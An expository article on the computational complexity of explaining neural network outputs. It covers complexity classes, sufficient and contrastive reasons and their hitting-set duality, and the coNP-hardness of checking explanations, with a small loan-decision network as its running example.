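# The Computational Complexity of Explaining a Neural Network's Output

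## What is the question, and how is its difficulty measured?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting the function to examples. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can read every weight and, for any input, record every intermediate value, or activation, usually in a fraction of a second. But explaining why the network gave a particular output can take more computation than anyone will ever have. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, addresses how much computation each kind of explanation takes for each kind of network.

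Adolfi and van Rooij, in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that finding a circuit in a neural network faces an irreducible computational obstacle. A circuit here is a subset of the network's internal parts that suffices to produce a given behaviour in response to a given stimulus. People usually blame failure to find one on incomplete wiring diagrams, or on parts that an experimenter cannot reach, but the proof assumes that all such obstacles are absent. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* describes a folklore, common in psychology, linguistics, neuroscience and AI, that the freedom to observe and disturb every part of a network is a shortcut to theories of cognition and to safer applications. If that folklore holds for any task, it should hold for finding circuits.

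Explaining a network's output is difficult because an explanation, even of a single output, is a claim about many inputs, whereas running the network shows what it does on only one. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) describes a hypothetical classifier that approves a loan although the applicant's credit history is shorter than ten years. A strict justification might have to list six facts about the applicant, such as income, debt and time in employment. The list is a justification only if the classifier would approve every applicant who shares those six facts. If the application form has thirty yes/no entries, the remaining twenty-four can take nearly 17 million combinations of values, and one refusal among them makes the justification false.

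### The network

Theorists mostly work with a plain kind of network. In the version that Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define, an input x is a list of n numbers, each 0 or 1, and each position in the list is a feature. The list passes through k layers. Layer i takes the list h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ that the layer before it produced (with h⁽⁰⁾ = x), multiplies it by a matrix of weights W⁽ⁱ⁾, adds a list of constants b⁽ⁱ⁾ called biases, and applies a simple function f⁽ⁱ⁾ to each entry of the result:

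h⁽ⁱ⁾ = f⁽ⁱ⁾(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾).

In every layer but the last, f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer has a single entry, to which it applies the step function, giving 1 (yes) if z ≥ 0 and 0 (no) otherwise. Such a network is called feed-forward because values only move forward through it.

A network with four inputs is enough to show the mechanism. Its first layer computes h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1). h₁ is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise; h₂ does the same for x₃ and x₄. The output is step(h₁ + h₂ − 1), so the network outputs 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or x₃ and x₄ are both 1. For example, on the input (1, 1, 0, 0), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0, and the output is step(0) = 1.

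Engineers usually train a yes/no classifier with a smooth output curve, the sigmoid, instead of the step. But the trained classifier decides by which side of a threshold the final number falls on, and the step function records that. Inputs of 0 and 1 make the possible inputs finite in number and easy to count. Barceló and colleagues chose them for simplicity and say they still cover several practical cases; Koriche and colleagues first convert continuous quantities into yes/no features, such as whether the applicant's income reaches a certain level. The weights are fractions because complexity theory measures running time against the length of a problem's written description, and an arbitrary real number has no finite description. A network's size is the number of binary digits needed to write down all its weights and biases.

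Current language models contain many components that this definition omits. A question that is hard for plain networks is at least as hard for any richer family that includes them, but an efficient method for plain networks may not work for the richer family.

### The size of the search

With n binary features there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. For n = 20 that is 1,048,576, and a computer that runs the network a billion times a second can try them all in about a millisecond. For n = 100 it is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the same computer would need 40 trillion years, some three thousand times the age of the universe. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the MNIST images of handwritten digits, has 784 features and about 10²³⁶ possible values. Faster hardware helps little, because doubling the speed allows only one more feature in the same time.

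Running a network once takes little computation by comparison. With 784 inputs, a hidden layer of 100 units and one output, it takes 78,500 multiplications. A question about all inputs can sometimes be answered without trying them all. For the four-input network, inspecting the weights is enough. The question is whether a method more efficient than exhaustive search works for every network, and complexity theory has terms for problems where such a method probably does not exist.

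### Problems, reductions and classes

A decision problem is a yes/no question with infinitely many possible instances. "Does this network output 1 on this input?" is a decision problem, and a particular network and input form an instance of it. Restricting the answers to yes and no loses little generality. Instead of asking for the smallest change to an input that alters the output, theorists ask whether changing at most k features can alter it. If this yes/no question is hard to answer, finding the smallest change is hard too.

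An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of the instance. A running time of n³ grows eightfold when the instance doubles in length, while a running time of 2ⁿ doubles with each added feature. P is the class of decision problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and it includes running a network.

NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Lance Fortnow gives an example, the Clique problem, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. He asks whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. coNP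 contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. One is whether a network outputs 1 on *every* input, because a single input with a different output proves that the answer is "no".

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would then solve A quickly too, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it is also in the class. Clique and satisfiability are both NP-complete. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a Boolean formula (one made of AND, OR and NOT) true.

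All this applies to ReLU networks because they can compute logical operations. Barceló and colleagues write NOT x as relu(1 − x), and the AND of m inputs as relu(x₁ + … + x_m − (m − 1)), which is 1 only if every input is 1. Combining the two gives OR. A computer can therefore turn any Boolean formula into an equivalent network in polynomial time, and deciding whether a network outputs 1 for at least one input is NP-complete.

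They use the same trick on a question much closer to explanation. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some pairs. The Vertex Cover problem, also NP-complete, is to decide whether some set of at most k vertices touches every edge. They build a network with one input per vertex that outputs 1 exactly when every edge has at least one endpoint set to 1. If the graph has an edge, the network outputs 0 on the all-zero input. Changing at most k inputs can turn that 0 into a 1 exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices. For a triangle, changing one input leaves an edge uncovered, but changing two is enough. So a program that could quickly find the smallest change that alters a network's output could also quickly solve Vertex Cover, and with it every problem in NP.

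Some questions about networks appear to be harder still. Theorists describe them using oracles, which are imaginary subroutines that answer any question from a given class in a single step. Σ₂ᵖ is what NP becomes with an oracle for NP problems, and its typical question has the form "is there a choice such that, whatever happens next, the result is yes?" In practice, verifiers play a role similar to the oracle's. They are programs that prove a statement about a network's output over a whole region of inputs or refute it with a counterexample. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) explains that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial number of calls to a verifier is enough to solve a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem. The paper concludes that the worst case takes exponentially many calls, but the assumptions imply only that the number outgrows every polynomial.

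An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and its counterpart in #P is to count the solutions. PP contains the related yes/no problems, such as "do more than half of the candidates work?", and NP^PP is NP with an oracle for PP. Seinosuke Toda proved that every problem in Σ₂ᵖ, and in a whole hierarchy of classes above it, reduces to #P, a theorem recalled in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Researchers usually believe that P, NP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P strictly increase in difficulty, but nobody has even proved that some #P problem can't be solved in polynomial time.

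One question per class, with the answer for the four-input network, makes the differences easier to see.

| Class | Question about a network | Answer for the four-input network |
|---|---|---|
| P | Does it output 1 on the input (1, 1, 0, 0)? | Yes |
| NP | Does it output 1 on at least one input? | Yes, for example on (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| coNP | Does it output 1 on every input? | No; on (0, 0, 0, 0) it outputs 0 |
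| Σ₂ᵖ | Does some setting of x₁ and x₂ give output 1 whatever x₃ and x₄ are? | Yes, x₁ = x₂ = 1 |
| #P | On how many inputs does it output 1? | 7 of 16 |
| PP | Does it output 1 on more than half of all inputs? | No |
| NP^PP | Does some setting of x₁ and x₂ give output 1 for more than half of the settings of x₃ and x₄? | Yes, x₁ = x₂ = 1 |

With only four inputs, the question in every row is trivial. For networks in general, each question from the second row down is complete for its class, with the inputs split into two groups where the question requires it. This is again because networks can represent arbitrary formulas.

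### When the answer is small

The classes above do not distinguish between the parts of an instance. That can be too pessimistic for explanations, which are of little use unless they are short. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological studies according to which people can handle only about four or five interacting variables. A method might therefore work well even if its running time grows very quickly with the length of the explanation, as long as it grows slowly with the size of the network.

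Parameterized complexity studies this possibility, and the standard example compares Vertex Cover with Clique. To look for a vertex cover of size k, an algorithm can pick any edge that the vertices chosen so far do not touch. One of the edge's two endpoints must be in the cover, so the algorithm tries each in turn, with one fewer vertex left to choose. After k rounds there are at most 2ᵏ cases, and the total time is about 2ᵏ times the size of the graph. No comparable method is known for Clique. Trying all groups of k vertices in a graph of n vertices takes time on the order of nᵏ, so the exponent grows with k. In a graph of 10,000 vertices with k = 20, the first method checks about a million cases, and the second checks about 4 × 10⁶¹ groups.

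A problem with parameter k is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a fixed polynomial in the length of the instance, where f may be any computable function, however fast it grows. Vertex Cover is fixed-parameter tractable, but Clique is believed not to be. The class W[1] consists of the problems that reduce to Clique by reductions that bound the new parameter by a function of the old one, and a problem is W[1]-hard if Clique reduces to it in the same way. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares the role of the assumption FPT ≠ W[1] in this theory to that of P ≠ NP in classical complexity theory.

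A reduction shows that its target is at least as hard as its source, but the target may be much harder. The reduction from Vertex Cover to networks therefore does not show that the smallest-change question is fixed-parameter tractable.

### What a hardness theorem asserts

If an explanation problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for it fails on some network and input. The hardness result does not identify the instances where a given algorithm fails, and they may look nothing like a network that anyone has trained. Fortnow makes the same point about NP in general, noting that solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. NP-hardness also concerns how running time grows with instance size, so it has no direct bearing on one fixed network with twenty inputs, where exhaustive search is quick.

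NP-hardness alone does not imply that the time must grow like 2ⁿ. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that P ≠ NP rules out polynomial time for NP-complete problems but leaves open how fast they can be solved. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, used to answer that question for formulas with three variables per clause, but an algorithm described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) refuted it in October 2026. P ≠ NP remains open and widely believed.

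For networks, though, 2ⁿ is still close to the best known general bound. Brunner and colleagues point out that for formulas whose clauses can be any length, it remains open whether any algorithm improves on 2ⁿ by a constant factor in the exponent, say to 2^(0.99n). Translating a formula into a network adds no inputs, so a general method that took 2^(0.99n) steps, times a polynomial in the network's size, to decide whether a network ever outputs 1 would settle that question too.

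### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

Barceló and colleagues used this framework to compare kinds of model. Practitioners commonly say that decision trees and linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, and Barceló and colleagues wanted to formalize this claim. For a given question about a model's output, they call one family of models strictly more interpretable than another if the question is in some complexity class for the first family and hard for a strictly higher class for the second. For example, if a question is in P for decision trees and NP-hard for networks, decision trees are strictly more interpretable with respect to that question, provided P ≠ NP. Their results mostly agree with what practitioners say. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) has since applied parameterized complexity to models whose decision logic is visible, and warns against assuming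 that this visibility makes them easy to explain.

In their 2020 proposal, Barceló and colleagues call complexity a formal proxy for interpretability. They do not claim that it is the right notion, and they note that most definitions in the literature refer to human beings and their subjective understanding. A computer can easily answer questions about a linear model with ten thousand weights, but the answers may mean nothing to the person reading them. Barceló and colleagues also found that the complexity ranking of decision trees and linear models reverses when the question changes.

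## What counts as an explanation of one output?

The ranking of decision trees and linear models can reverse because "explain this output" can mean several different questions. Someone refused a loan might ask which facts decided the outcome, what would have to be different, how much each fact counted, or which part of the lender's software produced the refusal. Each question needs a different kind of answer, which must be defined before anyone can say how hard it is to compute. All four questions concern local explanations, which account for one output on one input, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.

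The four-input network can model the lender's decisions. Suppose an output of 1 means refusal, and features 1 to 4 are low income, high debt, a recent missed payment and the lack of a guarantor. The lender then refuses everyone who has both a low income and high debt, and everyone who recently missed a payment and has no guarantor. Applicant 1111 has all four problems, while applicant 1110 has the first three but does have a guarantor.

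### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features which, held at their actual values, force the same output whatever the other features are. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the standard definition. For a model f and an input x, a set S of features is a sufficient reason if

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible input z.

For applicant 1111, low income and high debt together, {1, 2}, are a sufficient reason for the refusal, and so is {3, 4}. Low income and a missed payment, {1, 3}, are not sufficient, because the lender approves applicant 1010, who has both.

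A sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added, so the complete application is always a sufficient reason, though a useless one. Theorists use two standards to pick out short reasons. A reason is subset-minimal if removing any feature would stop it from being sufficient, and minimum if no other reason has fewer features. Every minimum reason is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal reason may not be minimum. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a university admissions classifier with four features: work experience, good grades, a pass in the entrance exam, and applying for the first time. For a student with all four, work experience and good grades are enough for admission. Passing the exam and applying for the first time are also enough when combined with either work experience or good grades. All three sets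 are subset-minimal, but only the pair is minimum.

Shih and colleagues called such sets prime-implicant explanations, after an older notion from the theory of Boolean functions. A prime implicant of a formula is a set of variable settings that guarantees the formula is true, but no longer does so if any setting is removed. It is a property of the whole classifier, and it explains a particular output when the actual input has those settings, as *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) points out. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applied the idea to neural networks under the name "abductive explanation". Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction, the hypotheses are the feature values, and the background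 theory is a set of constraints describing the network. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses the name "sufficient reason" only for subset-minimal sets, while Barceló and colleagues also apply it to sets that are not minimal.

A refused applicant can use a sufficient reason to contest the decision, because a single approved applicant with a low income and high debt would prove the reason false. A sufficient reason can also expose discrimination against other people. In an example from Darwiche and Hirth, a college admits applicants who have passed an entrance exam and meet at least one of four further conditions, among them high grades and a rich hometown. Susan has passed the exam and has both. The decision to admit her is unbiased, since her grades would have got her in whatever her hometown. But the exam and the hometown form one of her subset-minimal reasons,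 so the exam alone is not enough. The classifier is therefore biased, because there must be someone who passed the exam and is rejected, but would be admitted if only their hometown were different.

### Contrastive reasons

A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can change so that the output changes. Formally, S is a contrastive reason if

f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for at least one input z.

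Applicant 1111 has to remove both grounds for refusal, so its subset-minimal contrastive reasons are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Applicant 1110 needs only a higher income or a lower debt, so its subset-minimal contrastive reasons are {1} and {2}. The size of a minimum contrastive reason is the smallest number of features that must change to alter the output. Barceló and colleagues use this quantity in their reduction from Vertex Cover.

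Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, took the notion from an observation about people, who usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. They match sufficient reasons with the question "Why did I get the loan?" and contrastive reasons with "Why didn't I get the loan?". A model with many possible outputs makes the second question ambiguous until the person names the alternative they had in mind. With two outputs there is only one alternative, and *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the distinction between contrastive and counterfactual explanations then blurs. (A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different input that would have received a different output.)

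The definition of a contrastive reason takes no account of what a person can change. The reason {2, 4} amounts to practical advice to reduce the debt and find a guarantor. The reason {1, 3} satisfies the definition just as well, although nobody can undo a missed payment. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives age as another example of a feature that an explanation may include but nobody can change.

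### Each kind determines the other

Applicant 1111 has two subset-minimal sufficient reasons, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and every contrastive reason contains a feature from each. For any model and input, every contrastive reason shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason. A set "hits" a family of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them, and a hitting set is minimal if removing any member would stop it from hitting the whole family. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal contrastive reasons, and vice versa.

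Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. To prove this, suppose a sufficient reason S and a contrastive reason C have no feature in common. By definition, some change to the features in C alters the output. But that change leaves every feature in S at its actual value, so the output cannot change, which is a contradiction.

Conversely, suppose S is not a sufficient reason. Then some change to the features outside S alters the output, so those features form a contrastive reason that S does not hit. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the sets that hit every contrastive reason. Hitting the subset-minimal ones is enough, because every contrastive reason contains one of them. So the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that hit every subset-minimal contrastive reason, as the theorem requires. For the other direction, suppose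 C is not a contrastive reason. Then no change to C alters the output, so the features outside C form a sufficient reason that C does not hit.

Ignatiev and colleagues translated both kinds of reason into sets of contradictory logical constraints, instead of arguing from the definitions in this way. They then used a theorem that Reiter proved in the 1980s for diagnosing faulty systems. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) gives a direct proof that also covers inputs with missing values.

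It follows, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states, that a feature belongs to some subset-minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some subset-minimal contrastive reason. For applicant 1110, the missed payment belongs to neither kind of reason, so it played no part in the refusal by either standard. It also follows that a minimum sufficient reason is a smallest set containing at least one feature from every contrastive reason, which *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) uses for computation. When every contrastive reason has exactly two features, finding such a set is the Vertex Cover problem. The four contrastive reasons for applicant 1111 are the edges of a square with corners 1, 3, 2 and 4, in that order, and the two sufficient reasons are its smallest vertex covers.

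### Probabilities, scores and circuits

A single exception is enough to disqualify a sufficient reason, even if the exception is an applicant who could hardly exist. Bassan and colleagues report the common criticism that this rigidity makes reasons too large or uninformative. A probabilistic sufficient reason relaxes the requirement. It is a set S for which

Pr[f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S] ≥ δ,

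where z is a random input and δ is a chosen threshold. Barceló and colleagues give an everyday version, in which a journal tells a rejected author that it accepts only one in twenty papers that do not cite the journal itself.

If each of the lender's features is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the lender refuses five in eight applicants with a low income, and three in four of those who also have a missed payment. Low income is therefore a probabilistic sufficient reason for refusing applicant 1111 at δ = 0.6. Setting δ = 1 gives the original definition. The applicant learns that most people with a low income are refused, but this depends on the assumed distribution of applicants. If low income and high debt usually go together in the real population, five in eight underestimates the refusal rate for people with a low income.

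Adding a fact to a probabilistic reason can also invalidate it. For applicant 1110, low income again gives a probability of five in eight, but adding that the applicant has a guarantor lowers it to one in two. The proof of the duality does not apply to probabilistic reasons.

An attribution score assigns a number to every feature. The most common choice is the Shapley value, which is one of the explanations whose complexity *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the expected output when features are fixed one by one in random order. By symmetry, the four features of applicant 1111 all get the same score. The scores measure how much each problem counted, but they don't show that the applicant would still be refused without the income and debt problems, or would be approved without the income and missed-payment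 problems.

The remaining notion is the circuit, a part of the network that still reproduces the behaviour when the rest is removed or overwritten. The lender's network has two hidden units, h₁ for low income combined with high debt and h₂ for a missed payment combined with no guarantor. If an engineer overwrites h₂ with 0, applicant 1110 is still refused, but overwriting h₁ instead leads to approval. For applicant 1111, either unit alone is enough for a refusal. An engineer could use this information to repair the software, but it means nothing to the applicant until someone has worked out what h₁ computes.

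### Are these explanations for people?

A lender that must give applicant 1111 an explanation can choose between two equally short sufficient reasons, and under the definition it may always give the less embarrassing one. A larger network can offer far more choices. Consider a network of the same design with 60 features in 30 pairs, which outputs 1 when both members of at least one pair are 1. It outputs 0 on the all-zero input, and each subset-minimal sufficient reason for that output fixes exactly one member of every pair. There are 2³⁰ such reasons, more than a billion, each with 30 features.

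The problem also occurs with ordinary data. Shih and colleagues explained a classifier that predicts the party of US House members from 16 votes. They found 30 subset-minimal reasons for the classification of one Republican, and the shortest two contained nine votes each. The classifier had 506 such reasons across all possible voting records, and each contained at least nine votes.

Darwiche and Hirth propose reporting all the sufficient reasons, joined by "or", which they call the complete reason. For applicant 1111 it is "low income and high debt, or a missed payment and no guarantor". They allow the word "because" only when there is a single sufficient reason, so it can be used for applicant 1110, who was refused because of low income and high debt, but not for applicant 1111. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) recommends the complete reason for decisions with exponentially many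 sufficient reasons, and in the 60-feature example it is short: "every pair contains a 0". An algorithm can extract the complete reason in linear time when the classifier is a suitable kind of Boolean circuit, but the hard part may be getting the classifier into a convenient form. Shih and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to compile even a naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest probabilistic models, into an ordered decision diagram.

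Most of this literature assumes that shorter explanations are easier to understand. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) cites Miller's 1956 work on human memory to estimate that more than nine features are probably too many, and the shortest reasons in the voting example are already at that limit. But a short explanation can still be hard to understand. Hardly anyone could say what nine pixels of a photograph have to do with a cat. An explanation can also be awkward when it fixes a familiar feature at an exact value, such as an income of 31,250. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes "inflated" explanations, which instead give the whole set of values that would preserve the output. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) acknowledges that formally sufficient features may not be the ones people consider important, and calls for user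 studies.

Experiments with users give mixed results. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people judged loan applications, most of them with help from an AI system and some with one of four styles of explanation. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than explanations that gave each feature a weight, yet an exploratory analysis associated the counterfactual ones with more accurate decisions overall. Twelve participants praised rule-based explanations, the style closest to sufficient reasons, as useful and easy to understand, while twelve complained that they were hard to understand or gave no reasoning behind the rules.

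Another study, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), found that people understood a model better when they were given counterfactuals with a range of values than when they were given no explanation, but this did not necessarily enable them to reproduce the model's decisions.

For some inputs, no sufficient reason exists. When every input has the same list of features, the complete input is always a sufficient reason, but texts and molecules vary in size, and one can contain another. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, use the reviews "great" and "not great". If an explanation is a piece of the text, then no piece of "great" can guarantee a positive verdict, because the negative review "not great" contains it too. They prove that every input has a sufficient reason exactly when no input contains another with a different label.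 Of ten datasets of molecules, proteins and sentences, nine violated this condition. Violations were most frequent in a collection of sentences and phrases labelled by sentiment, where 21% of the items occurred inside an item with the opposite label, partly because many of those items are phrases cut out of longer sentences in the same collection. The problem goes away if the explanation can also cite what is absent, for example that no word comes before "great".

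### Reasons and mechanisms

Sufficient and contrastive reasons depend only on which output the model gives to each input. If a decision tree and a network with a million weights agree on every input, they have the same reasons. This allowed Shih and colleagues to replace a probabilistic classifier with a decision diagram before explaining it. These explanations therefore contain no information about how the model arrives at its outputs. One participant in Cau and Spano's experiment called the explanation helpful but "hard to trust due to not knowing the mechanisms behind the AI".

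*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over whether neural networks are explainable to this difference. Some people want a justification in terms of the input, which can be given, while others will accept only an account of the operations that produced the decision. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that explanation methods contain unstated assumptions about whether an explanation exists and whether anyone can know it, and that these assumptions affect the value of the result. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, want philosophers to help with such questions as ongoing partners in the research.

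*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the most detailed philosophical proposal. It accepts an account of a network's mechanism as valid only if the account concerns the network itself, refers to real things inside it, traces a causal chain step by step, and makes predictions that could turn out false. A sufficient reason easily meets the last condition, because one counterexample refutes it, but it doesn't describe a causal chain. A circuit comes closer to meeting all four conditions.

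To choose between valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary. They call an explanation E hard to vary if it is a local maximum of log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true and k(E) is the complexity of E. Small edits to such an explanation make it either less accurate or needlessly complicated. Subset-minimal reasons are similar, because dropping a feature makes the claim false and adding one only makes it longer.

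The philosophical criteria do not always identify a single best explanation, and neither does examining the network's internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research groups that studied networks trained on the same mathematical task and proposed incompatible mechanisms that had both seemed valid.

These criteria also do not determine what a listener needs. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) borrows a distinction between an explanation's "likeliness", which is how probable it makes the thing explained, and its "loveliness", which is how satisfying the user finds it. The paper counts simplicity among the most important parts of loveliness and says that researchers need to test explanations on real users.

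### A model's account of itself

A language model that screens loan applications can also generate a sentence that reads like an explanation from a person, such as "The refusal was due to the applicant's low income." That sentence is another output of the same network, produced from a different input, and the computation behind it need not resemble the one behind the refusal. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* notes that when a network learns to produce explanations along with its decisions, nothing guarantees that the same operation generated both.

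*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) counts an ordinary-language description of a model as an explanation only if it predicts the model's outputs over some stated range of inputs. The paper's example is a classifier that seems to tell cows from camels but actually tells meadows from deserts. That description is an explanation because one can test it, for instance with a picture of a cow in a desert. The paper also requires that an explanation be open to criticism and not rest on authority, which rules out believing a model's account of itself merely because the model produced it.

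For applicant 1111, the sentence about low income could mean that low income is enough for refusal, or that a higher income would have brought approval. Both claims are false of the four-input network, as two reruns show, one with everything except the low income changed and one with only the income changed. Low income does belong to one of the sufficient reasons, however. If the sentence implies nothing about other inputs or about the network's internal parts, no observation could count against it, and it gives no information about why the refusal occurred. It would be better to say that low income and high debt together always lead to refusal. A single rerun could refute that claim too, but confirming it requires ruling out every exception.

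## How hard is it to check an explanation and remove what is superfluous?

A lender that says "low income and high debt always lead to refusal" is making a claim about every applicant who has both. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can check such claims for every ReLU network.

The checking problem is to decide, given a network, an input x and a set S of features, whether S is a sufficient reason for the network's output on x. A "no" answer always has a short proof, namely an input that agrees with x on S but gets a different output, so the problem is in coNP. Barceló and colleagues proved that it is also coNP-hard, and therefore coNP-complete.

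### From a formula to a network

Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula is always true. An equivalent proof starts from unsatisfiability, or deciding whether a formula is always false. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete because satisfiability is NP-complete. It stays coNP-complete when the formula is an AND of m clauses, each an OR of at most three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation.

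The reduction builds a network with one input per variable, and translates the formula piece by piece:

- NOT x becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with literals a, b and c becomes 1 − relu(1 − (a + b + c)). If all three literals are 0, the relu gives 1 and the clause is 0. If at least one literal is 1, the relu gives 0 and the clause is 1.
- The AND of m clauses is again relu(sum of the clauses − (m − 1)).

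The last layer subtracts 1 from this value and applies the step function, so the network outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. Only the relus require hidden units, because the next layer's weights and biases can carry out the subtractions from 1. A formula with a thousand clauses becomes a network with 1,001 hidden units.

The reduction also constructs an input to explain. It picks any clause, sets the variables in it so that all its literals are false, and sets every other variable to 0. The formula is false on this input, and the network outputs 0. (A clause that contains both a variable and its negation is always true, so the reduction discards such clauses at the start.)

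The empty set is a sufficient reason for the output 0 exactly when the network outputs 0 on every input, which happens exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast method for checking sufficient reasons would therefore also decide unsatisfiability quickly.

Two variables are enough to follow the construction. The formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂)

gives the first-layer units relu(1 − x₁ − x₂), relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁), each of which is 1 when its clause is false. On the input 00 the first unit is 1, so the network outputs 0. On 11 all three units are 0 and the network outputs 1, so the empty set is not a sufficient reason for the 0 on 00. Adding a fourth clause, (not x₁ or not x₂), adds the unit relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 on 11. Each of the four inputs now makes exactly one clause false. The network always outputs 0, and the empty set is a sufficient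 reason.

A small change to the network avoids using the empty set, which nobody would offer as an explanation. Suppose the network has an extra input y and outputs 1 if y is 1 or the formula is true. For the same input as before with y = 0, the output is 0. The set {y} is then a sufficient reason exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and y matters because changing it to 1 changes the output. Checking a reason takes longer when it leaves more features free. If a reason fixes all but ten binary features, 1,024 runs of the network are enough to check it.

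Contrastive reasons are also hard to check, because a set of features is a contrastive reason exactly when the remaining features are not a sufficient reason. Checking one is NP-complete. But if the lender also states the new values, such as a lower debt and a guarantor, the applicant can confirm the claim by running the network once. Sufficient reasons have no comparable short proof in general, unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. An applicant who doubts a sufficient reason may have to repeat a very long computation or trust someone else's.

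A sufficient reason is also a rule of the form "if these features have these values, the output is 1". *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that checking whether such rules hold for a ReLU network is coNP-complete. The result also covers rules that require only M of N conditions to hold.

### Verification

Engineers usually encounter this problem as neural network verification. A verifier takes a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and checks whether any input in the region violates the condition. To check whether S is a sufficient reason, engineers use the set of inputs that agree with x on S as the region, and require the output to stay the same. When a check fails, the verifier returns a counterexample. If it checks {1, 3} as a reason for refusing applicant 1111, for example, it can return applicant 1010, whom the lender approves.

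*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier and applied it to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for instance, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. They also stated that verification is NP-complete. It is NP-complete rather than coNP-complete because they ask whether a violation exists, whereas checking a sufficient reason means asking whether no violation exists.

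Inputs such as speed and distance are real numbers, which makes NP-completeness harder to prove correctly. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired a gap in each half of the original proof.

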